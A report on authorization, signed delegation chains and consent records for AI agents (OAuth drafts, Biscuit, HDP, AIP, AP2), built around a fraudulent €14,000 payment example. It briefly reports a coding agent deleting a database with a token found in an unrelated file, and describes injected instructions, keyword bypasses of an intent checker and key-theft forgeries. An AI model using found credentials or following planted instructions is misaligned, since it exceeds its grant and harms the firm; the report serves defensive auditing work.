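If every field were filled in, an investigator would have the time of the hop, its limits and the office agent's own confirmation of it. But most of the fields that would help are optional. A minimal record contains only the two agents, the time, a short summary and the server's signature. The limits at each hop then appear only in the successive tokens, and the service usually sees only the last of these. An investigator would have to recover the earlier tokens from somewhere else, which the claim was supposed to make unnecessary. A firm that adopts the draft for auditing should make the optional fields compulsory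 for its own agents.

The draft enforces attenuation, the rule that a hop may narrow authority but never widen it. The office agent could pay no more than €10,000 at a time, so the server would have to reject any attempt by that agent to delegate a limit of €15,000 for Omar's exception. The firm would have to extend the office agent's own permission for that invoice and then delegate again, which would produce a new record dated 09:22 or later. This is clumsy, but it leaves better evidence than changing the limit without a new delegation.

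Omar's name would still be missing. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens &amp; HITL* (DeCock, 2026), a review of the summer's identity standards, describes an early draft that would connect the approval to the token more directly. The service rejects the agent's request and returns a signed description of the exact operation that needs approval. The authorization server finds the right person to ask and, if that person agrees, issues a token for that operation only. The payment software could then have required approval for the €14,000 order itself, including the account number, instead of relying on an agent to report that somebody had approved it. The server would also have to record who answered in order to connect Omar to the token.

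Attenuation also compares each hop only with the one before, so it can miss permissions that were already broader than what the user approved. In the example from Liu and colleagues, a user confirms a message that lets a shopping assistant "manage cart". The first agent passes on permission for both cart and inventory operations, and the next passes on only a stock check for one item. A service that checked only whether permissions shrink at each hop would find nothing wrong. Yet the stock check is arguably outside what the user agreed to, and the sample token includes a note that rates this expansion "medium".

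The authorization server can pause a delegation and ask the user. Liu and colleagues recommend this for financial transactions, among other cases, so the server should have asked Lena at 09:05 before letting the office agent delegate payments. If the server skips the question because an earlier permission covers the hop, it should log that decision so that an investigator can tell which hops Lena reviewed and which the earlier permission allowed.

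The draft's rule for checking delegation chains has an error. Its records run from newest to oldest, and a service is supposed to check that they connect. The rule requires the delegator in an older record to match the recipient in the next newer one. In the draft's own example, agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, so the rule compares A with C and rejects a valid chain. It should compare the recipient in the older record with the delegator in the newer one, which are both B.

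Each hop also adds a record to the token, which makes it longer. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes per record, so five hops add 2.5 to 5 KB. The token has to fit into a request header, where many systems allow 8 KB in total. They suggest a default maximum of five hops. A token could instead carry a reference to a chain stored on the server, but investigators could then read the chain only for as long as the server keeps it.

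### Describing the actors

An entry such as `"sub": "payment-subagent"` is ambiguous when two organisations are involved, because both may have an agent with that name. RFC 8693 allows an `act` claim to include the issuer of the identifier, and McGuinness's actor profile requires it. The profile also recommends a `sub_profile` field that classifies the actor, for example as a service or an AI agent. Another optional field records the actor's cryptographic key, mainly for audits and troubleshooting.

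The profile applies the same structure to three kinds of token, so a server can keep the actor's description when it converts one kind into another. It doesn't standardise how the server identifies the actor. If the payment software's log labelled the 09:25 actor an AI agent, the firm would still have to find out whether the server had checked this or copied it from a registration form.

In January 2025, Tobin South, the lead author of the OpenID Foundation's white paper, and other researchers had proposed a different approach. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* described separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation between them. It also proposed translating permissions that users express in ordinary language into access rules that others can audit. Because the delegation token exists only to connect the user and the agent, it gives an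 investigator more definite evidence of the connection than two names side by side. The paper is a research framework, however, and services would need a shared format before they could rely on it. *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft from August 2025, would instead name the agent when the user gives consent.

### Requests that leave the firm

A chain of names inside the firm's tokens doesn't help the bank, which has its own authorization server and no reason to accept the firm's tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, standardise a way to carry the information across. A trust domain here is a group of systems that rely on the same authorization server. For the payment, the steps would be:

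1. The payment software exchanges the subagent's token at the firm's server for a signed grant addressed to the bank's server.
2. It presents the grant to the bank's server.
3. The bank's server checks the firm's signature, identifies the subject and issues a token of its own.
4. The payment software sends the order with the bank's token.

This would replace the client credentials grant, which lets the bank identify only the firm's software. The bank's log could then include Lena and the agents.

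The second server's token may well lack claims that were in the original token, because either server may add, change or remove claims along the way. Schwenkschuster and colleagues call this claims transcription and give four reasons for it. A person may have different identifiers in the two domains, such as `johndoe@a.example` in one and `doe.john@b.example` in the other. The first organisation may want to withhold information that the second doesn't need. The client may ask for narrower permissions, and the second server may copy claims from the grant into its own token. Their specification doesn't define a format for the resulting claims.

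The bank's server must also refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject. The bank knows the firm as a customer but may have no record of Lena, so the firm's server might replace `lena` with the firm's customer number. The bank would then have the principal it needs but no delegation chain. DeCock writes that the receiving side learns who originally authorised the request and what they were allowed to do, but it does so only if both servers preserve those claims. To connect the bank's entry to Lena, the firm needs its own record of which token it exchanged for which grant.

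Liu and colleagues would require the bank's server to copy the `delegation_chain` claim into its token, but their draft contradicts itself about the signatures. In one passage, the service verifies each record with the key of the server that first issued it. In another, the receiving server re-signs all the earlier records with its own key. If the bank's server replaced the firm's signatures, the bank's copy would no longer prove that the firm had vouched for the 09:05 hop, and the bank would want that proof in a dispute with the firm.

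Inside the firm, an order may pass through several programs, such as a fraud check and an accounting system, before it leaves. Transaction tokens are meant for this part of the path. According to DeCock, such a token is short-lived and records who started the transaction, for what purpose and with what parameters. If every program logged the same token's contents, an investigator could follow the €14,000 order through all of them and look for where the account number changed. The investigator could find the change only if the firm had included the account number among the parameters, and it was missing from Omar's prompt.

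A transaction token shouldn't leave the firm, because it can reveal how the firm's internal systems work. DeCock describes another draft that combines transaction tokens with identity chaining. The firm's server reads the full token, removes what the bank doesn't need and issues a grant with the rest. The firm keeps the complete account of the transaction, and the bank has to ask for it.

### Standards, working-group drafts and individual proposals

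Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A working group may later adopt it, but it can become a standard only after several rounds of review. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the OAuth working group alone. Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group can discuss a proposal, as it did at its meetings this autumn, without accepting it.

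| Proposal | Standing | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, with `act` and `may_act` | Proposed Standard | RFC 8693, January 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Working-group document, approved and awaiting publication in August 2026 | 17, of 19 July 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft | 08, of 2 March 2026 |
| Actor profile | Individual draft | 00, of 30 April 2026 |
| `delegation_chain` | Individual draft | 00, of 6 June 2026 |

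Identity chaining is the closest of the newer proposals to everyday use. The working group's write-up of *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* lists implementations from Keycloak, Okta and Auth0, all makers of sign-in software. Transaction tokens are further behind, though the group has adopted them as work, according to its document list, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

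The two proposals that would add most to the chain are the least settled. Individual drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. The April version of the actor profile expired on 1 November, although McGuinness had published a companion draft, *OAuth Actor Proofs*, in July. The `delegation_chain` draft expires on 8 December. A firm that builds its audit records around either draft should expect the field names to change.

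### Different parties in the same field

The most common field in all these tokens, `sub`, doesn't always identify the same kind of party:

| Token | Where the user appears | Where the agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| Actor token in the example by Jones and colleagues | Nowhere | `sub` |
| New token in the same example | `sub` | `sub` inside `act` |
| Sample token by Liu and colleagues | `sub` | `sub` inside `act` |
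| Sample token by Kühlewind and Birkholz | A list of the parties involved | `sub` |

Jones and colleagues consistently use `sub` for the party a token is about, which is the actor in the actor token and the user in the new token. But an authorization server that logged the `sub` of every token it handled would record the payment subagent and Lena in the same field within a second of each other. McGuinness reports that in ordinary access tokens, too, `sub` may identify a person, a service account, a running program or an AI agent, and that services depend on private conventions to tell them apart.

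Suppose the invoice archive follows RFC 8693, while the firm bought its payment software from a supplier that puts the agent first. Their logs might contain these entries:

```
Invoice archive:    sub=lena              act=invoice-subagent        action=read-invoice
Payment software:   sub=payment-subagent  parties=lena,office-agent   action=pay
```

An investigator who searches both logs for `sub=lena` will find the invoice but not the payment, and may conclude that the payment had nothing to do with Lena. Someone who learned from the payment software that `sub` means the agent could read the archive's log and wrongly conclude that Lena opened the invoice herself. The archive's `act` field would correct that mistake, but many systems log only `sub`. Either mistake would make the combined timeline wrong, even if both tokens were genuine and both logs were accurate.

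This gets worse when identifiers change between organisations. If the bank's `sub` is the firm's customer number, the same field identifies Lena in the first log, an agent in the second and a company in the third. A program that joins logs by matching `sub` values would treat them as three unrelated parties.

The firm can avoid most of the confusion by translating the claims when it writes its logs. Each entry would have one field for the principal and another for the actor, regardless of the field names in the token. It would also include the token's issuer and the original claims, in case the translation was wrong. Somebody has to know each issuer's convention to set this up, and has to keep a dated record of it because a software update can move Lena's identifier from one field to another without changing any field's name. An investigator reading last year's entries by this year's convention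 would then confuse her with her agent.

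## Chains in which every party signs its own step

With token exchange, the authorization server writes every name in the delegation chain, so anyone who reads the chain has to trust that server. In another design, each party that passes authority on signs an entry for its own step and links it to the previous entry. If a firm rented its office agent from a supplier, and the supplier denied that the agent had passed authority on, the firm could then produce the agent's signature as evidence.

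Surapani and colleagues find that a few early proposals broadly agree on keeping the whole chain, narrowing the permissions at each hop and leaving evidence for an audit. They call this a shared intuition and not yet a consensus. The proposals differ in whose key signs each hop, which determines what the chain can prove.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

Tokens with permissions that the holder can narrow are older than AI agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced one kind, called a macaroon. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

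Suppose the firm's payment software issues a macaroon that allows payments, and the office agent adds two conditions before passing it on:

```
code 0 = HMAC(root secret, token identifier)
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "each payment at most €10,000")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "only before 12:00")
```

Each code is the key for the next. The token contains the identifier, the conditions and only the last code. Its holder can add a third condition but can't remove the second, because that would require code 1. The payment software has the root secret, so it can recompute the codes and check every condition.

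A macaroon controls access well but is poor evidence. Any holder can add a condition, and the authentication code doesn't show which holder did. Only the issuing service can check the macaroon, and anyone who knows the root secret could have forged it.

Biscuit, a later token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A party signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks, each containing a new public key. The token also carries the private key that matches the latest block's public key, and the holder uses it to sign the next block. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole series.

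By default, services ignore any permission added in a later block. In one example, the first block allows its holder to read one file, and the holder appends a statement that it may also read a second. The service checks only the first block for permissions, so it refuses access to the second file.

By default, Biscuit's signatures don't identify the parties. The keys inside the token are throwaway keys not tied to any party, so an ordinary block shows only that some holder added it. To prove that it added a block, a party has to include an optional external signature made with its own key.

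### Attenuation as a formula

Let Pᵢ be the set of requests that the party at hop i may make. Attenuation then means:

Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ

The permissions at each hop are a subset of those at the previous hop. Therefore, Pₙ ⊆ P₀ for a chain of any length, and no agent can gain a permission that the first grant didn't include.

Macaroons satisfy the rule automatically. If Cᵢ₊₁ is the set of requests that satisfy a new condition, then Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ ∩ Cᵢ₊₁, which can't be larger than Pᵢ. In other designs, each party states the new permission in full, and the service has to compare it with the old one. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) reduces this comparison to five values. The action and the resource must stay the same, the number of calls and the expiry time may not increase, and the number of further hops allowed must fall. The system treats a request for wider authority as malformed, not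 merely as one to refuse.

Attenuation limits each recipient, but not all of them together. If Lena had set a total of €10,000 for the morning, the office agent could have given two payment subagents €10,000 each. Both hops would have satisfied the formula, and the subagents could have spent €20,000 between them. Some system outside the tokens has to keep a running total of the spending.

### Human Delegation Provenance

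The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) is meant to record which person authorised a task and how it reached each agent. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, described it in March on behalf of the company Helixar. For Lena's instruction, it would work like this:

1. The firm's system creates a token that identifies Lena and contains her request in ordinary language, the tools she allows, an end time and a session identifier.
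2. It signs these fields with its private key, using a common signature method called Ed25519.
3. When the office agent takes up the task, the token gains an entry with the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of what the agent is doing.
4. A new signature covers this entry, the first signature and all earlier entries.
5. The payment subagent's entry follows in the same way.

If anyone alters an entry, its signature and all later ones fail verification. But in the current version, the firm's system signs every entry with the same key it used in step 2. As Dalugoda acknowledges, the signature proves that the issuer recorded a hop, but not that a particular agent produced it. An outsider therefore has to trust one party for the whole chain, as with nested `act` claims. Dalugoda planned to give agents separate keys in the next version.

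In March, a recipient had to check seven things before relying on a token: the version, the expiry time, the first signature, the numbering of the entries, their signatures, the maximum number of hops and the session. The October draft, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, drops the expiry and session checks and forbids services to use the token in any access decision. Dalugoda's reason is that a second system able to refuse requests gives attackers another target and can interfere with the first. An invalid or missing token now only produces a finding for an auditor. The drawback is that requests keep working when entries are missing, so the firm has to look for gaps before it needs the record.

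Removing the last entry also leaves a valid chain, because each signature covers only what came before it. If someone deleted the payment subagent's entry, an investigator would see an intact chain ending with the office agent. The October draft therefore treats completeness separately from tampering. It also allows a component outside the agent's control, such as a gateway, to record the hops. This is better than relying on an agent to report its own steps, especially if that agent is under investigation.

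Dalugoda says a ten-hop chain takes under 2 milliseconds to check and is 4 to 8 KB in size, but describes no experiment behind these figures.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, comes closer to a chain in which every party signs. The Agent Identity Protocol builds its longer chains on Biscuit and would handle the payment as follows:

1. The firm's system signs a first block with its identity, the permissions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations.
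2. The office agent adds a block that names itself and the payment subagent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. It signs this block with its own key.
3. The payment subagent attaches the token to its request.
4. The payment software fetches the firm's public key from the firm's web domain and checks the signatures. It also checks the permissions, the expiry time, the number of delegations and that each one has a reason.
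5. After paying, the subagent may add a signed block with the cost and a hash of the result.

The office agent can generate a fresh key for each short-lived subagent and use the public key as its identifier. Fifty runs of the payment subagent would then have fifty identifiers, so an investigator could pick out the 09:25 run.

However, there is a gap between steps 2 and 4. In Prakash's walkthrough, the service fetches only the public key of the system that started the chain. That key is enough to check a Biscuit token, but to confirm that the office agent signed its block, the service would also need the agent's public key and an external signature. A firm that wants proof of each agent's part needs software that adds and checks these signatures.

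Prakash tested two implementations, one in the programming language Rust and one in Python, on a single Apple computer:

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a token with one hop | 1,000 runs | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a token with five delegations | 100 runs | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Size | Chains of up to five delegations | 340–380 bytes per delegation |
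| A task with two calls to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 runs | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |
| Invalid tokens | Six kinds of attack, 100 attempts each | The software rejected all 600 |

Judging by the timings, signature checks probably wouldn't slow agents down noticeably, although the tests didn't include traffic between data centres. The attack results are less informative than they look, because the 600 trials repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each, and plain signed tokens also stopped four of the six kinds. Plain tokens missed excessive delegation and an empty reason because only the new protocol has rules about these, and its rule on reasons would have accepted "routine".

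None of the attacks involved an agent misusing permissions it had. The payment to the false account would have passed every check if it had been for €9,000.

### Evidence after an incident

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asked what signatures an investigator would need when agents belong to different organisations. In their system, the software that runs an agent signs a hash of each output the agent releases. The agent itself never holds the key. They then compared three ways of linking a record to the one above it, which they call its parent:

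- In a signed list, the child organisation includes a hash of the parent's record in its own record and signs the result.
- In a Merkle chain, the child's record contains a single hash calculated from all the records so far. This arrangement makes it possible to prove that one earlier record belongs to the chain without showing the others. Again, only the child signs.
- In a co-signed graph, the parent and the child both sign the same statement about the hop.

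The important difference appears when an attacker steals a key:

| Attack | Signed list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chain without any key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Using the child's key to claim a parent that never delegated | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Using one organisation's key to rewrite its own later records | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Using both organisations' keys to invent a hop | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

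Suppose the firm rented its payment subagent from a supplier, and a thief stole the supplier's key. With a signed list, the thief could copy the hash of one of the office agent's records and sign a claim that the office agent had delegated a payment. The claim would pass every check, because the format doesn't require the office agent's agreement. In AgentCap the delegating party signs each hop, so a thief with only the recipient's key couldn't forge the delegation. But the recipient could still deny having accepted it, unless the recipient had to sign too.

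At Lena's firm, one organisation runs all three agents, and a second signature would add little if the same system held all the keys. Liu and Yu recommend the signed list for this situation. The signed list was also the fastest to check, taking 24 microseconds for a chain of depth five, compared with 73 for the Merkle chain and 499 for the co-signed graph.

Speed matters less between organisations. In a test with a real language model and 30 tasks per design, tasks took an average of 813 ms with the co-signed graph, 826 ms with the simpler signed list and 771 ms with no evidence at all. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the simpler list took longer than the graph. Liu and Yu also ran the co-signed graph on three Amazon servers in separate data-centre zones, where checking took about 5 ms and all 1,000 valid chains passed. However, an agent can't delegate if the parent organisation's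 signing system is offline or doesn't respond.

They also altered chains in 27,000 ways, for example by removing a record from the middle, and their software rejected every one. They present this as a check that the software follows its own rules, and the test can't reveal an attack that nobody thought to include. All the designs also depend on a trustworthy list of organisations and keys, because an attacker who could register as a legitimate supplier wouldn't need to forge anything.

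### A second human at the root

Omar's approval doesn't fit into Lena's chain. Lena allowed payments of up to €10,000, so a payment of €14,000 is outside P₀ and therefore outside every later set of permissions. If the firm wants to keep attenuation, Omar has to make a grant of his own:

```
Lena, 09:00 ──> office agent, 09:05 ──> payment subagent ──> payment, 09:25

▲
Omar, 09:22 ───────────────────────────────────┘
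```

The record is now a graph with two human roots. The subagent holds two grants, so there must be a rule for combining them. Let L be the set of payments that Lena's chain allows and O the set that Omar's grant allows. If the subagent could make only payments in both sets, L ∩ O, the €14,000 payment would fail. The rule has to allow any payment in either set, L ∪ O.

But one grant must cover the whole request. If software combined Omar's €15,000 limit with the other terms of Lena's grant, which isn't restricted to one invoice, the subagent could pay up to €15,000 on any invoice, which neither of them had allowed. The record should therefore show which grant the firm's software relied on for each payment, such as Omar's for the payment at 09:25.

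Separate roots also make the effect of a cancellation less obvious. If Lena had withdrawn her permission at 09:23, Omar's grant would have remained valid unless something tied it to hers. HDP can link a second person's token to the first by including the first token's identifier, with each token keeping its own signature. The same kind of link can also mean that the second token replaces the first, which would be wrong here because the subagent still needed Lena's permission for the other invoices.

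Both grants rest on the firm's authority, so the firm could sign a statement of what Omar may approve. Attenuation would then apply again, because O must be a subset of what the firm allowed him.

The firm could avoid the second root by planning for exceptions. Macaroons allow a condition that only a third party can satisfy, such as proof that a user belongs to a certain group. At 09:00 the firm could have issued permission for payments of up to €15,000, on condition that an approver agreed to anything above €10,000. Omar's approval would then have met that condition without widening the permission. This is tidier, but somebody has to set the higher limit before anyone knows which invoice will need it.

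Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, proposes a similar requirement for delegation between organisations. An agent could pass on the condition or make it stricter, but never remove it. The approval would cover one exact action and work only once. If the subagent tried to pay the invoice again at 09:30, the record would show a genuine approval and a refused payment, because the first payment had used up the approval. A refused attempt must not use up the approval, or an attacker could waste Omar's approvals by submitting orders that almost matched them. Two projects told Reece that they meet most of this requirement, but neither yet passes the condition along the delegation chain.

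### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody used a certain private key to sign a certain statement. Each further conclusion requires other evidence:

| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The office agent signed the statement | Records of which programs and people could use its key |
| The agent understood the task | Lena's instruction, compared with what the agent told the subagent |
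| The order was harmless | The source of the amount and the account number |
| The delegation was the reason the payment went through | Proof that the subagent had no other way to pay |

The first conclusion fails if several programs share a key or if an administrator can sign with it. Even when only one agent can use the key, an attacker may control what the agent signs. Every signature would still be valid if, as in Dalugoda's example, a planted instruction led a genuine agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading summary.

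Investigators can easily overlook the last conclusion in the table. Reece points out that an agent may hold a valid delegation and still act through another credential, such as its owner's saved login. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. If it had also held a signed chain for its routine task, that chain would have been accurate but irrelevant to the deletion. Reece wants chain-checking software to report only that the delegation presented was valid, and to return "indeterminate" if asked whether that delegation governed the action.

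### Checking intent along the chain

A subagent can stay within its permissions while doing something its principal never wanted. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, tried to detect this by comparing each delegated task with the original request. A central service signs all the delegations and makes three checks first:

1. It rejects tasks that contain suspicious words such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the new task contradicts the original goal.
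3. If the model finds a contradiction but the task contains ordinary work words such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious ones, the service lets it through.

The third check reduces false alarms, but it also gives attackers an obvious way past the second. They can include "verify" and avoid the listed words.

Without special training, the language model detected 1.7% of malicious tasks. After Patil trained it on 190 examples of government delegation, it detected 88.3% in cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from training. The intent check caught 13% of carefully reworded attacks.

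Patil reports that the complete system stopped all 150 attacks in a benchmark and blocked none of its 366 legitimate tasks. Two simpler checks, which allow only listed operations and listed types of output, stopped all 150 attacks without the intent check. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and concedes that the benchmark included only categories of attack that some part of the system could catch.

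Better training may not solve the problem, because the same words can describe a proper task and an improper one. One of Patil's examples is a request to compile outreach data on veterans for partner organisations, which could mean helping veterans or selling their details to insurers. The 09:25 payment is harder still, because "Pay this supplier's invoice" matches Lena's instruction exactly and the fault was in the account number.

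AgentCap has a better check for this case. A firm can mark the recipient of a payment as a protected value, and the software then refuses any recipient that appears only in untrusted content. If the firm had classed emails as untrusted, AgentCap would have blocked the payment to the false account number. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in two public benchmarks, which together contain about 2,000 attack cases. However, the protection depends on correct labels. If someone had already copied the false number into the firm's trusted supplier list, the payment would have gone through.

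### Signed chains or a central server

Most firms would find a central server easier to deploy. They already have one for sign-ins, while signed chains require a key for every agent and new checks at every service. Few agent systems are ready for signed chains. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed systems signed its requests cryptographically. Biscuit is the most mature starting point. It has libraries in several programming languages, and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a progress review in July 2026.

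A central server also gives the firm a fuller record of what agents delegate. Each token exchange normally leaves an entry in the server's log, whereas the holder of a macaroon or Biscuit token can narrow its permissions and pass it on without contacting a central server. If the recipient never uses the new token, the firm may never learn that it existed.

Revocation involves a compromise in both designs. Biscuit gives every block its own revocation identifier, and a derived token contains all the blocks before it. The firm could therefore stop the office agent and both subagents at once by revoking the first block, whereas with token exchange, cancelling one token does not necessarily cancel those derived from it. But the service still has to know which blocks to refuse, and late notice is as much a problem as with self-contained tokens. Reece would make a service refuse requests when its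 stored revocation information exceeds a maximum age. AIP relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour, which is still a long time for an agent that can make payments.

Signed chains are most clearly useful between organisations, because the recipient can check them without calling the sender's server. The recipient can therefore keep working when that server is down, and the sender doesn't learn of every request. An investigator can also check a chain years later, even if the issuer has closed, as long as somebody kept the public keys and a record of when they were valid. Ed25519 signatures may not stay trustworthy indefinitely, because a powerful enough quantum computer could forge them.

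For an investigation inside Lena's firm, token exchange with complete server logs would provide almost the same evidence for less work. Signed hops are worth the effort where another organisation, such as the bank or the supplier of a rented agent, might dispute the record. A firm can also combine the two designs. In AgentCap, a central policy engine issues the first token, which may last only 30 seconds, and agents sign any further hops themselves. A gateway then checks every signature and looks for revocations at each hop before letting a request through.

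## Consent records and mandates

Every delegation chain begins with a person, and the later tokens and signatures depend on what that person agreed to. In the payment case, that is Lena's instruction at 09:00. A consent record is evidence of what the person agreed to before the agent began acting.

Such a record differs from the other traces of Lena's instruction. Her prompt contains only the words she typed, which may include wishes that no software turned into a limit. The token from her consent determines what a service will accept but doesn't include the text she read before agreeing. An approval, such as Omar's at 09:22, concerns one step the agent has already proposed, whereas Lena agreed before the agent had opened any invoices.

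A consent record doesn't give access to anything, as Blackburn and colleagues point out about their own record of a grant to an agent. The record is permanent evidence that somebody granted authority, so a service has to check separately whether that authority still stands.

### What a consent record has to preserve

Suppose Lena set her limits on a screen in the firm's software. The record of her consent would need these items:

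| Item | Reason for keeping it | In Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| The wording shown | She could agree only to what she could read | The text beside the "allow" button |
| The version of that wording | The firm may rewrite the screen later | The version in use that morning |
| The agent | Consent to one agent doesn't extend to another | The office agent |
| The purpose | Limits alone would also permit unrelated payments | The week's supplier invoices |
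| The limits | They separate permitted steps from excessive ones | €10,000 per payment, until 12:00 |
| The time | Consent has to come before the agent's first step | 09:00 |
| Any withdrawal | Later steps lose their basis | None |

The purpose is the easiest item to lose because most tokens have no field for it. Without a recorded purpose, a €9,000 payment to a car dealer would look as proper as a payment to a supplier. A withdrawal of consent needs its own dated entry. If the firm deleted the consent record when Lena changed her mind, it would lose the evidence that she had consented to the earlier payments.

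The grant record that Blackburn and colleagues propose also has other fields, including the permitted recipients, a limit on total spending and whether the agent may pass on its authority. Lena settled none of these in her instruction.

### Data protection and the single click

The best-known legal duty to keep consent records comes from data protection law. Article 7(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that relies on consent to process personal data to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. A database field containing only "yes" would hardly be enough, because it doesn't show what the person agreed to. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the organisation needs to record both when the person consented and when they withdrew consent.

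ISO/IEC TS 27560, an international technical specification from 2023, gives these records a common structure with four parts. The first is a header that identifies the record and the person. The second describes the processing, including the privacy notice, the purposes, the kinds of data and how to withdraw consent. The third identifies the organisations involved, and the fourth lists events, such as giving or withdrawing consent, with their times. The specification also describes a receipt that the person can keep, which would let Lena show that the firm had changed its copy. Because the specification is about personal data, a firm would have to add its own fields for spending limits and delegation.

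Consent to data processing is different from authorisation to act, even when one click gives both. A traveller who clicks "agree" while setting up a travel agent program may be consenting to the use of health details for a special meal and also authorising the program to buy tickets. If the traveller later withdraws consent, the company must stop using the health details on that basis, but a ticket already bought remains valid. If the traveller instead cancels the authority to buy, the program can make no more purchases, but the company may still hold the data.

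Article 7(2) requires a written request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from any other matters in the same document. Lena can authorise the office agent to open invoices, but she can't consent to data processing on behalf of the suppliers' employees named in them, so the firm needs another legal basis for that processing. It should keep separate records of the authorisation and any data consent, even if both refer to the same click.

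### Naming the agent on the consent screen

In ordinary OAuth, the consent screen identifies the program that wants access. If that program is an application hosting several agents, the user may not learn which of them will act. *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, by Senarath and Dissanayaka of the software company WSO2, adds the agent:

1. The agent gives its identifier to the client, which is the application that handles access for it.
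2. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server with that identifier in a new parameter, `requested_actor`.
3. The server checks that it recognises the agent and may show a consent screen.
4. If the user agrees, the server issues a short-lived code for this user, client and agent.
5. The client returns the code with an actor token that authenticates the agent.
6. The server checks that this is the agent the user agreed to. It then issues an access token with the user in `sub`, the client in `azp` and the agent in `act`.

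The check in step 6 stops one agent from using consent that the user gave to another. The process can also start when a service refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow. The service's reply lists the missing scopes, so an investigator could match the consent to the refused request that prompted it.

However, the resulting token doesn't prove that the user saw the agent's name, because the draft makes the consent screen optional and only recommends that it identify the agent. An investigator would need the server's own record of the screen. The agent named in the token's `act` claim is also not necessarily the program that sent the request, because in the draft's main sequence the client calls the service and may then pass the result to the agent.

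The *OAuth 2.0 Extension* draft lapsed in February 2026, but later individual drafts have similar aims. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) would identify the particular agent instance and obtain the user's consent without adding new claims to the token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would combine evidence of consent with delegation over several hops.

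### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A mandate is a signed consent record that a service can check before it acts. The most detailed public design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026, and work on the standard now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent looks for products and buys them. The merchant sells the products, and the merchant's payment processor handles the payment. The credential provider, often a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. The trusted surface is a screen where the user reviews the agent's proposal and gives consent, and it must run on predictable code without a language model.

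The two types of mandate are the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. Each can be closed, meaning it applies to one exact purchase, or open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

| Mandate | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | None needed | User | Merchant |
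| Open Payment | None needed | User | Credential provider and payment processor |
| Closed Checkout | User | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment | User | Agent | Credential provider and payment processor |

With the user present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent writes the content of both closed mandates and sends it to the trusted surface.
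3. The trusted surface displays the content, confirms the user's identity, for example by fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart it signed and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment.
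7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so neither will match the cart if anyone changes an item or a price in it. Each receipt contains a hash of its mandate, so an investigator can start from a receipt and work back to the mandate and the cart.

If the user will be absent, the agent must repeat back its understanding of the task, and the user must confirm it. The user then signs open mandates, which contain the limits on the purchase and the agent's public key. Later the agent finds a suitable product, writes the closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open one, and the merchant and credential provider check that the purchase is within the limits. If either can't tell, it can bring the user back to confirm. The user's signature covers only the limits,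 so an investigator should treat it as prior consent, not as approval of that particular purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements for the user's signature. In the first, the user has a credential from an outside issuer, which others trust to ensure that the trusted surface obtains proper consent. In the second, the company that supplies the agent holds the key and signs after its own screen has recorded the user's agreement. If the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence in the second case comes from a company with an interest in the outcome.

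The limits can include permitted merchants, products, payees and dates, a price range, and a total budget for repeated purchases. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price fit the standard fields, but "close to the main stage" doesn't, unless the agent can list every acceptable ticket in advance. Developers may define new kinds of limit, but a merchant or payment provider that doesn't recognise one must treat the check as failed.

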